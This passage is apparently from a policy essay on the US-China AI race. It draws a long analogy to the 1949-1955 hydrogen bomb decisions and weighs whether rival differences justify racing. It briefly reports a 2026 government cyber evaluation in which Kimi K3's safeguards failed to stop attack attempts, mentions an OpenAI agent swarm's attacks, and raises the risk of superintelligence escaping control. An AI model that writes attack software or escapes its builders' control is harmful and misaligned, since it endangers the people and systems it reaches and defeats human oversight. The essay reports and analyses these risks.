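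Some evidence suggests that American racing could push China to race by weakening the people there who argue for safety rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is only one remark, but it makes sense, because a Chinese official who proposes a delay for testing must now explain why China should wait when the Americans have announced that they won't. American opponents of regulation have made the same argument about China, for example in the campaign against a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models.

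Once enough of the bank's customers believed the rumor, each was right to withdraw his money. Likewise, if American racing did push China into a race, the people who had predicted a race would seem to have been right all along, and it would be very hard to show them that they had been wrong.

### Could a faster race be a safer one?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps accepts much of Jervis's account but concludes from it that the sooner AGI arrives, the shorter the most dangerous period will be. In her essay in the RAND collection, she argues that the danger is greatest in the long period before AGI, when each state knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close its rival is, and so assumes the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other badly and stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

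Kreps also thinks AGI could help states understand each other better once it exists. A president could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or whether a sanction was likely to lead to shooting. If several governments used similar systems and got similar forecasts, they would be less likely to surprise each other.

Kreps's argument is a useful corrective to the idea that slower is always safer. A half-hearted slowdown in which everyone keeps working in secret could be worse than rapid progress in the open. But her argument depends mostly on the openness. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and energy use, and she wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, whereas a race in this debate's sense is a competition to get a secret weapon first. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays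 secretive may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. The Cold War comparison also supports openness more than speed, because spy satellites, not faster missile building, did much to end the uncertainty about missiles.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite case in the same collection. He thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. He writes that AI companies used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. The two also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is anywhere near right, racing can't shorten the uncertain period by much. Speeding up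 to end it sooner makes sense only if it is nearly over and we are sure that going faster is safe.

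## What happened when both sides built the hydrogen bomb out of fear?

The hydrogen bomb is the best-documented case of two countries building a terrible weapon because each expected the other to build it. Since the Cold War ended, historians have been able to read Soviet records alongside the American memoranda of 1949 and compare what each side feared with what the other was doing.

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, mainly deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger, with no upper limit. In 1949 American physicists expected the "Super", their name for the hydrogen bomb, to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody had yet found a way to make it work.

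The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. Nearly everyone in Washington was astonished anyway, as the weapons physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Within weeks, some of President Truman's advisers wanted him to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

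### The advisers who said no

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met on October 29 and 30 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of them would recommend it.

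In the same report they asked for more atomic bombs, for versions suited to the battlefield, and for tests of "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes an atomic explosion more efficient. But they objected to the Super because it would destroy hundreds of square miles, and nobody could use it without killing huge numbers of civilians.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and they hoped that an American refusal would set an example. To people who worried about the Russians, they replied that it was "by no means certain" that the Russians would have the weapon within a decade, and that an American program wouldn't deter them from trying. They also argued that if the Russians did build a Super and used it, America's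 large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. That last claim mattered most, because if it was right, coming second would not be a disaster.

Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel laureates, used even stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought that a cheater's test could very probably be detected even without inspectors, and that the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

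The five commissioners then split three to two against building the bomb, with their chairman, David Lilienthal, in the majority. Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, on November 9. All five accepted that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the Americans. They also agreed that it might threaten the United States more than Russia, since a ship could carry a bomb too big for any plane. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, called a refusal "a gesture of good faith" and pointed out that it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

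Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss disagreed. They wanted to approach the Soviet government through secret channels, propose controls on weapons of mass destruction, and build the Super if that failed. Two of the weapon's strongest opponents and two of its supporters all advised Truman to seek an agreement with Moscow.

### The advisers who said yes

The leading advocate was Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942. According to York, the advocates argued that the Russians would get the Super sooner or later, so an America that gave it up would at best become a second-class power and at worst surrender. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

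Strauss (1949) wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that "the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". He doubted that a "government of atheists" would give up a weapon on moral grounds, and he feared that a Soviet project might be well on its way to completion. He also thought the Kremlin wouldn't believe an American renunciation. And if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, restarting the work might look like preparation for war. Smyth had counted it an advantage that restraint was easy to reverse, but this also makes a promise of restraint hard for a rival to trust.

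Strauss wrote this letter sixteen days after the commissioners' memorandum. He no longer mentioned secret talks and wanted the work to proceed "with all possible expedition".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They added that American restraint would not prevent other countries from developing it. They offered no evidence of a Soviet program. The United States knew nothing about Soviet work on hydrogen bombs until August 1953, according to the historian David Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996).

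Senator Brien McMahon, the head of Congress's atomic energy committee, made the longest and most combative case for the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, he accused the scientists who opposed it of contradicting themselves. He argued that if the Super could do no more than the bombs America already had, there was no reason to single it out for objection, and if it could do far more, those bombs could not be an adequate reply. By his figures, it would take about 23 atomic bombs to match a Super that destroyed 150 square miles, and about 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000.

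McMahon's worry fitted 1949 better than 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a weapon comparable to the Super. The United States had roughly 170 atomic bombs in 1949, enough to match about seven of the smaller Supers, but more than 2,000 by the end of 1955. The scientists could also have told him that deterrence doesn't grow in proportion to damage. McMahon put the areas of Moscow and Leningrad at about 120 and 110 square miles, so a few dozen atomic bombs could already destroy both cities, and a Soviet leader undeterred by that prospect would hardly be deterred by a Super.

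McMahon agreed with his opponents that arms races lead to war and that American cities were in the most danger. But he wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if Russia got the Super first, whereas there was a chance of survival if America did. He dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal as "a mere paper pledge". He wanted Truman to tell the United Nations that America could build the weapon, and to call for effective international control.

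### What Truman asked and what he ordered

Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. A State Department official later wrote that the president asked his advisers only one question, whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he told them there was no choice. By this account, he did not ask whether the Russians were building one or whether they would stop if the United States did.

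In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had told the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His private order, a letter to Lilienthal summarized in NonProArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), was narrower. He asked only for a study of whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace to the Commission and the Defense Department.

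Truman's advisers had seen a problem with this. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes a passage from their paper in which they asked whether a program to find out if the bomb worked would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that came after it. They were right to ask, because the General Advisory Committee had explained that only exploding a Super, not theory or laboratory experiments, could settle whether it would work. After a successful test, the United States would have a working weapon and the Soviet Union would know it.

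Truman complained that the military had "blitzed" him, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he was never in much doubt about what he would do. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed that same month to spying for the Soviet Union. Holloway says the news came too late to influence Truman's decision, although Teller and others soon used it to argue for moving faster.

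### The view from Moscow

The physicist German Goncharov gives the fullest account of the Soviet side in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). He spent his career at the laboratory that designed the Soviet bombs, and he worked from a presidential archive that foreign scholars can't enter, so they can't check some of his account.

He shows that Soviet interest began in 1945, largely because of reports about American work from spies and newspapers. In October the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that it was now possible to make a bomb 100 times as powerful as those used on Japan. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, had a Soviet physicist ask Niels Bohr about this in Copenhagen. Bohr thought a superbomb of some new substance was "unreal", but his answer did little to reassure anyone. By June 1946 a small group of theorists under Yakov Zel'dovich was studying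 how to get energy from light atoms.

In March 1948 Fuchs met his Soviet contact in London and gave him a detailed description of the American design. Stalin had a translation by late April. He and his colleagues took it as direct evidence that the Americans might be making great progress. On June 10, more than nineteen months before Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its own laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb.

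The Soviet leaders were wrong about American progress. York says the Super had never had a very high priority at Los Alamos and had produced no practical result. The design also failed. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that every important point of the early American program had turned out to be wrong, and that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail in the same way. Soviet scientists worked on a version of the design, which they called the Tube, until early 1954. Teller feared that Fuchs had also revealed a more promising idea, using radiation to compress the fuel. Fuchs had, but Soviet scientists didn't see its importance, and neither did Teller until 1951. The espionage gave the Soviets some useful ideas and a strong reason to hurry, but it didn't give them a workable bomb design.

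Andrei Sakharov, later the Soviet Union's most famous dissident, was one of the physicists who joined the work in June 1948. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he had turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he didn't want to leave basic science or his teacher, Igor Tamm. Then the government recruited Tamm. Within months Sakharov had invented a different kind of bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which his colleagues called the Layer Cake.

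In his *Memoirs*, published after his death in 1989, Sakharov wrote that he had worked on the hydrogen bomb with such conviction because he and his colleagues believed the world would be safer if the two powers were in balance. They concluded that the Soviet Union had to have whatever the Americans had. He had thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war.

Strauss and Sakharov held the same principle on opposite sides. Each wanted his own country to be at least as well armed as the other. Both could have had this without any hydrogen bombs, since two countries with none are equally well armed, so the principle gave neither man a reason to go first. Each acted because he believed that the other side was already working on the bomb or soon would be.

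Truman's announcement then made the Soviet effort more urgent. After a planning conference in June 1949, Beria had made no new administrative decisions about the hydrogen bomb for over seven months. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996), the committee in charge of the nuclear program took it up within four days of Truman's order. On February 26 the government ordered a Layer Cake with a yield of a million tons of TNT, set a target date of 1954, and told its scientists to keep working on the Tube. Truman's announcement very likely influenced the timing, although Beria had needed to finish an atomic bomb first and may have been about to return to the hydrogen bomb anyway.

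### Who got there first?

Each government first tested a device that fell short of a usable hydrogen bomb, which has caused a lot of confusion about who was ahead.

| Date | Country | Test | Explosive power | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | The first true hydrogen bomb design, but far too heavy for a plane |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 megatons | A very large atomic bomb |
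| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | 0.4 megatons | The Layer Cake, which a plane could carry |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | A hydrogen bomb that could be adapted for planes |
| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | The first Soviet bomb of the same type as Mike and Bravo |

If the Layer Cake counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was only nine months behind. But it was less powerful than King, and its design couldn't grow much larger. Mike, Bravo and RDS-37 all used a small atomic explosion to compress and ignite a separate charge of fusion fuel, which could be as big as the designers liked. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out how to do this in early 1951. Measured by that invention, the Soviet Union was three years behind. (Its designers had also cut the power of RDS-37 by about half, to protect people living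 nearby.)

Nearly everyone in the American debate misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have the hydrogen bomb. The scientists who doubted that the Soviets would have it within a decade were too relaxed, since it took them six years. Strauss was much too alarmed when he feared in 1949 that they might be close to finishing.

American tests pushed the Soviet program forward. A month after the Mike test, Beria ordered his officials to "marshal every effort". After the Bravo test, Soviet scientists realized that the Americans must have an efficient design that was neither the Tube nor the Layer Cake. That left only a two-stage bomb, and in March and April 1954 they worked out how to build one.

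People still disagree about how much else Soviet designers learned from American tests. York thought that radioactive fallout from Mike might have given them useful clues, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) goes further and argues that American tests gave other countries essential information for copying the bomb. Holloway concludes from Goncharov's evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. Sakharov remembered that colleagues had collected fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. Holloway is probably right about Mike, since the designers went on working on the Tube for another year. Bravo's influence is harder to judge. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Russians could have hit at the same time on an idea that Bethe had called "a stroke of genius".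 Knowing that a solution existed would have helped them a lot, but it may not fully explain how they found it.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* that Stalin and Beria already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought that if the Americans had given it up, Stalin and Beria would have suspected a trick or concluded that the Americans were stupid or weak, and pressed on either way.

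Sakharov's testimony is hard to dismiss because he had met Beria and later opposed the Soviet government at great personal risk. But he was 28 when Truman made his announcement, and he had no part in the Kremlin's decisions. Like anyone else considering the question, he had to infer what Soviet leaders would have done.

Some of the Soviet evidence supports him. The program was older than Truman's decision, and fear wasn't its only motive. In July 1950 the weapons laboratory considered a huge atomic bomb, 50 to 100 times as powerful as the first Soviet one, that might have matched the Layer Cake. Its scientific council decided that such a bomb couldn't replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because only fusion promised virtually unlimited energy. People who think like that won't necessarily stop because a rival has stopped. The American proposal for restraint also wouldn't have looked very restrained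 to Moscow, because the General Advisory Committee wanted to renounce the hydrogen bomb while building many more atomic bombs, at a time when the United States had some 170 of them and the Soviet Union had barely started.

Yet Goncharov's chronology also shows Soviet leaders reacting to the Americans at almost every stage. Holloway concludes that Fuchs's information, Truman's decision, Mike and Bravo all made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Soviet Union was probably going to build the bomb whatever happened, but it also built it faster because it was afraid. People who debate whether a rival will exploit restraint or be frightened by threats tend to treat these as alternatives.

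The delay could have mattered a great deal. Stalin died in March 1953, more than two and a half years before the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb. York hoped that American restraint might have put off the decisive inventions until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, who were both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He admitted that the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether was much less than even.

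McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, made a more modest case in *Danger and Survival* (1988). He argued that it was a mistake not to explore a ban, but he didn't claim that Stalin would have agreed to one. In 1952 he had been secretary to a government panel on disarmament whose members included Oppenheimer and the engineer Vannevar Bush. Both men urged the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to postpone the Mike test, and the panel was interested in an agreement by both sides not to test hydrogen bombs. The United States exploded Mike on schedule, three days before the presidential election.

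Sakharov's judgment doesn't fully answer Bundy, because it concerns how Stalin would have interpreted an American decision to stop, whereas Bundy wanted an offer that Stalin would have had to accept or refuse. If Stalin had refused, or had signed and then tested a bomb, the United States would have learned something and could have gone ahead with more support from its allies.

### If Stalin had built it anyway

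York's best argument assumes no Soviet goodwill. He asks how much worse off the United States would have been if it had given up the Super in 1950 but improved its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union carried on regardless.

York assumes that the United States would have started a crash program as soon as it detected the Soviet test of August 1953. By then it would have had better computers and the results of its booster tests, so he thinks the program would have taken no more time than the real one did, and perhaps a little less.

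| | First American test of a true hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable alternative world" | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's "worst plausible alternative world" | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable case, the Soviet test comes later than it really did because no Mike or Bravo test shows that a better design exists. Even in the worst case, the Soviet Union leads by about five months at most. York points out that it usually takes years to get from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States had greater production capacity. In the meantime, it would have had its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs, along with half-megaton bombs like King for the few targets that needed them.

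York's argument is weakest on the invention of 1951. He assumes that the Americans would still have made it on schedule, but Bethe thought it the kind of discovery that "does not occur in the normal development of ideas". Teller disagreed, saying that improvements to the early designs could well have led to it. If Bethe was right, nobody can say when either side would have found it, and the Soviet Union might have been first by years. York also considers only the military balance. Dean had warned Truman that a Soviet monopoly might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe, and five months is long enough for a political crisis.

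York and McMahon disagreed more about how much the United States would lose by misjudging Stalin than about Stalin himself. In any trust dilemma, the more a state would lose if it held back and its rival raced, the more confident it must be that the rival will hold back too. Suppose that a world without hydrogen bombs would have been 10 units better for the United States than one in which it alone had them. If the loss from holding back while Stalin built the bomb was just 1 unit, as York's account suggests, then a 10% chance of Soviet restraint was enough to justify American restraint. York could therefore recommend restraint even if he believed that Stalin would probably cheat. If the loss was 90 units, as McMahon's account suggests, the chance had to be more than 90%.

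### Could anyone have checked a ban?

Nobody could have searched the Soviet Union for secret laboratories in 1950. McMahon thought that the bomb's tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, might come from dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. But Fermi and Rabi's approach didn't depend on finding reactors, because a ban on tests would nearly amount to a ban on the weapon. No country could be sure that its hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and an explosion of several megatons is very hard to hide.

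The commissioners, including the two who favored building the hydrogen bomb, believed that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test of one. It had just detected the much smaller Soviet atomic test of August 1949, using a system that Strauss had pressed for to pick up distant explosions. Moscow did not announce that test until Truman had, and Holloway writes that without the system it might have remained a secret. York says that when the Soviets tested the Layer Cake in 1953, the Americans knew at once that it was partly a fusion bomb.

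McMahon replied that he had heard the traces of fusion fuel might not register on distant instruments, though he conceded that the blast of a full Super could hardly go unnoticed. He also asked what good it would do to know that Russia nearly had the weapon if America was too far behind to catch up. This is a problem for any agreement if cheaters are caught late. York's dates are the best answer, because they suggest that the Americans could have caught up before the Soviet Union had many bombs.

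A ban would have been harder to define than to monitor. The General Advisory Committee wanted to keep testing boosted bombs, which also involve fusion, and York thought this work would eventually have led to the ideas behind the Super. King, a pure fission bomb, was more powerful than the Layer Cake, which used fusion. Negotiators would have needed a limit on explosive yield that instruments could measure, such as one megaton. That limit would have allowed the Layer Cake but prohibited Mike, Bravo and RDS-37.

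### Was Truman's decision reasonable?

On the evidence he had, Truman was right to think the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Even the advisers who opposed the American project told him so. American intelligence had just missed the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years, by McMahon's estimate, so Truman could reasonably plan for a second surprise. The Soviet Union had in fact been working on a hydrogen bomb since before he was elected in 1948.

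Truman's failure to approach Stalin is harder to defend. Dean and Strauss had offered him a way to do it in secret, without giving anything up, while work on the theory continued. Strauss recommended the talks even though he feared that the Soviet bomb was nearly finished, in which case a few months of talks would have been a gamble. By Victoria's standard for rulers considering war, Truman was right to hear from people who opposed the project, but he should also have made Stalin a proposal before deciding.

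His critics' position had a weakness too, because they mixed their moral objection with doubts about whether the bomb would work. At the 1954 hearing that ended his government career, Oppenheimer called the 1951 design "technically sweet" and said he couldn't well imagine that the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known about it in 1949. He may have been trying to please his judges. But if he meant it, some of the committee's opposition would have disappeared as soon as the weapon became practical, which is when opposition would have mattered most.

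Each government was right that the other was trying to build the hydrogen bomb. The self-interested argument for building it could therefore be sound on both sides, or unsound on both if York was right that second place was safe. Sakharov could make the same argument as Strauss. That symmetry didn't show that either man was wrong, but it did show that neither had reason to expect his own side's bomb to calm the other.

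### From bombs to AI

The claim that China will build superintelligence anyway resembles the Joint Chiefs' claim about the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs were right that the Soviet Union would go ahead, but they didn't consider how fast. A frightened rival may build a technology sooner, even if it would have built it anyway. A few years' delay meant a different ruler in the Soviet Union, and in AI it could give researchers time to learn how to control the systems.

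A leader also helps its rivals whenever it shows that something is possible. Soviet scientists found the right design within weeks of the Bravo test, after years of failure, because they finally knew that a workable design existed. American AI companies publish their systems' test scores and sell access to the systems, so a competitor can learn far more from them than the Soviets could from a distant explosion.

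The comparison is less helpful to critics of racing when it comes to cheating. Breaking a ban on hydrogen bombs would have meant setting off one of the largest explosions in history, while a country could train a forbidden AI system inside a building and might never need a test that anyone else could see.

York's case for taking the risk also relied on the atomic bombs that America already had. People who argue about decisive strategic advantage disagree about whether anything could similarly deter a rival with superintelligence. If nuclear weapons still would, coming second in AI might be as tolerable as York thought coming second to the hydrogen bomb was in 1950. If they wouldn't, McMahon's fears about the hydrogen bomb fit AI better than they fitted the bomb itself.

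Restraint would also mean giving up more this time. The commissioners saw no peacetime use for the Super, so forgoing it meant forgoing only a weapon. AI has many peaceful uses, and even a limit on only the most dangerous systems would rule out some of the benefits people expect from them.

Both sides built the hydrogen bomb, neither has used it in war, and many people think it helped keep the peace. An advocate of racing might take comfort from that, but the two frightened governments had decades to learn caution, while a superintelligence that escaped control might leave its builders no time. Even the bomb's builders didn't always know what they had made. The designers of the Bravo test expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout sickened people on islands about 100 miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat,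 one of whom died.

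## Which differences between the rivals would justify only one of them?

Strauss and Sakharov could both argue for building the hydrogen bomb on the grounds that the other country might build it, because this was true of both countries. To justify racing for only one side, an advocate needs a fact that is true of only that side. Such facts are easy to find, but most don't help decide who should build superintelligence. For example, the United States has more aircraft carriers, and China has more high-speed trains.

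Suppose a patient could have a safer operation at another hospital, but the ambulance ride there might kill him. The other hospital's advantage is a reason to move him only if it is real, concerns the surgery, and is large enough to outweigh the risk of the ride. His family would also want someone who doesn't work at that hospital to confirm it.

For a difference between two countries to justify racing by only one of them, it must be real, and it must affect either how good or bad each side's victory would be for the world or how dangerous each side's racing would be. It must also be large enough to outweigh the risk that racing adds. Some of the evidence for it must come from people it doesn't favor, because informed people on the other side are often just as sure of the opposite.

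### How large is large enough?

Suppose an American official scores an American victory at 100 and loss of control at 0. She thinks racing would raise the chance of an American victory from 50% to 70% and the chance of losing control from 10% to 20%. The chance of a Chinese victory would then fall from 40% to 10%, with 20 of those 30 percentage points going to American victory and 10 to loss of control.

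The trade is worth making only if a Chinese victory scores below about 67, more than a third worse than an American one, because 30% of 67 and 20% of 100 are both about 20. In general, if racing adds *g* to the chance of one's own victory and *k* to the chance of losing control, the rival's victory must be worse than one's own by a fraction greater than *k*/(*g* + *k*).

| Racing adds this much to the chance of winning | It adds 5 points of risk | It adds 10 points | It adds 20 points |
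|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 11% worse | 20% worse | 33% worse |
| 20 points | 20% worse | 33% worse | 50% worse |
| 5 points | 50% worse | 67% worse | 80% worse |

Someone who expects the rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny might call it 90% worse, and would race in every case in the table. Someone who thinks people could live tolerably under either winner might call it 10% worse, and would race in none. Advocates rarely state their figure. The bottom row applies to a country that is already likely to win, since racing can't improve its chances much.

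### Form of government

Advocates mention the rivals' politics more than any other difference. Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* collects examples, including the investor Marc Andreessen's warning that a "much darker Chinese vision" could displace the American way of life. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity* suggests that the winner's politics might matter because it predicts that AGI will reflect its inventor's values and set the standards for later systems.

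If a democracy would make better use of superintelligence than a one-party state, that is a reason for the democracy to win and not its rival. But an advocate has to infer from a country's constitution what its government would do with unlimited power, and that inference requires two difficult steps.

Elections, courts and other restraints on the government would have to survive superintelligence, which could make a coup easier. They would also have to protect foreigners, who can't vote. How a government treats its own citizens is some evidence of how it would treat everyone else, but its conduct abroad is better evidence.

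The advocate can answer that a country with restraints on its rulers is still a better bet than one without them, even if the restraints might fail. That is reasonable, but a difference in odds is smaller than the contrast between freedom and tyranny that it replaces. The answer also gives a project that answers to Congress and the courts a much better claim to be justified than one that answers only to a president or a chief executive.

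A Chinese advocate could reply that a state that can order its companies to stop is a safer owner of a dangerous technology than a state whose companies lobby it to let them continue. The advocate could also quote Aschenbrenner, who said in an interview that one of the things at stake was "whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives" (reproduced in Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). A Party official would take that remark as a threat, though Americans may take it as a hope.

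Panickssery questions the size of the difference in another way, by denying that China is going to invade and topple the United States. The winner's form of government matters much less to the loser if the loser would keep its own government and merely be poorer or less influential, so the premise is strong only if the winner would dominate the loser.

### Declared aims

The two sides' statements also differ, but not in the way American advocates need. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of actions that speed up American innovation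 and "slow geopolitical rivals".

Kyle Chan, by contrast, told a U.S. House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming for practical uses of AI rather than AGI. His testimony passes the test about evidence because he spoke as an expert witness, not as a spokesman for Beijing. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defense, so neither side's aims are purely peaceful.

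An American can reply that public statements are weak evidence of a country's aims. Politicians and executives in a democracy boast to win votes and contracts, while a one-party state can keep its ambitions secret. This is a fair reason to give declared aims little weight, but someone who uses it can't then cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI as proof that China is dangerous.

Modest aims wouldn't justify Chinese racing either. If China began trying to reach superintelligence first, its aims would no longer be modest.

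### Care over safety

If one side is much more careful than the other, its racing might be less dangerous. The best recent evidence that the American side is more careful comes from two government institutes that jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attack software or break into a simulated company network. The institutes had to switch off the safeguards on the American models to run the same tests. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, and a company can't supervise a model that runs on other people's computers.

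But these safeguards stop people from misusing an AI system, and don't show that anyone can control the system itself. The swarm of agents whose attacks alarmed Amodei in 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The American models were also much better at hacking, completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while Kimi K3 completed 17. A Chinese official could fairly say that the American models had better safeguards but were also more dangerous.

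The American government's record is weaker than that of American companies. Rendall and colleagues write that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that in early 2025 its cost-cutting office set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI and AI safety.

A country that races because it is more careful than its rival gives up the care that was supposed to justify racing. Its greater care might justify building AI at a careful pace, but not racing to build it.

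### Who began it?

Two teenagers are racing their cars towards a school. One of them started the race by revving his engine at the traffic lights. A court might fine him more, but the other driver still has no reason to keep racing.

Who began the AI race likewise affects how much to blame each side, but not directly how bad either side's victory would be or how dangerous its racing is. It can matter indirectly as evidence of intentions, since a country that started a race without provocation may want more than safety. But Americans and Chinese choose different starting points. An American can begin with China's 2017 plan, and a Chinese official can begin with American chip controls or with the companies that asked Washington for help against China.

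Even if a country really is racing because its rival is, that gives it a reason to keep up but not to pull further ahead.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The lead is the easiest difference to measure, although the measurements disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

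In the spring of 2026, two respected sources differed widely on how far China trailed the United States in AI. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7%, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). CAISI (2026), the American government's center for testing AI, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

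Part of the explanation is that companies can prepare their models for public tests. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's scored 78%. A gap in percentage points is also a poor measure of how long one company would need to catch up with the other, because a few points near the top of a test may take months to gain.

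The argument started again in July with Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes an American analyst whose report said China had caught up. In 41 hacking tasks, though, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so in about 20. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that British testers found two slightly older Chinese models to be four to seven months behind in such skills, compared with six to ten months for the best downloadable models through most of 2025.

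By the end of the year the gap seemed to be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may be up to nine months behind, and blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that no Chinese model was among the top ten in the December ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January.

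Some of that increase comes from a new version of the ranking, which gives more weight to private questions and long, complicated tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month after the change. Huxiu's article is persuasive partly because it concedes a point against its own side. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

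No method measures the gap between Chinese and American models exactly. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals, so the gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth line through all of them. Most of the evidence that measures the gap in time fits an American lead of between four and nine months.

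### What a lead changes

A country that is ahead can justify racing by the fear that its rival might catch up, but not by the need to catch up itself. A rival that is behind has a more urgent fear, because it already faces the possibility that someone else will get superintelligence first.

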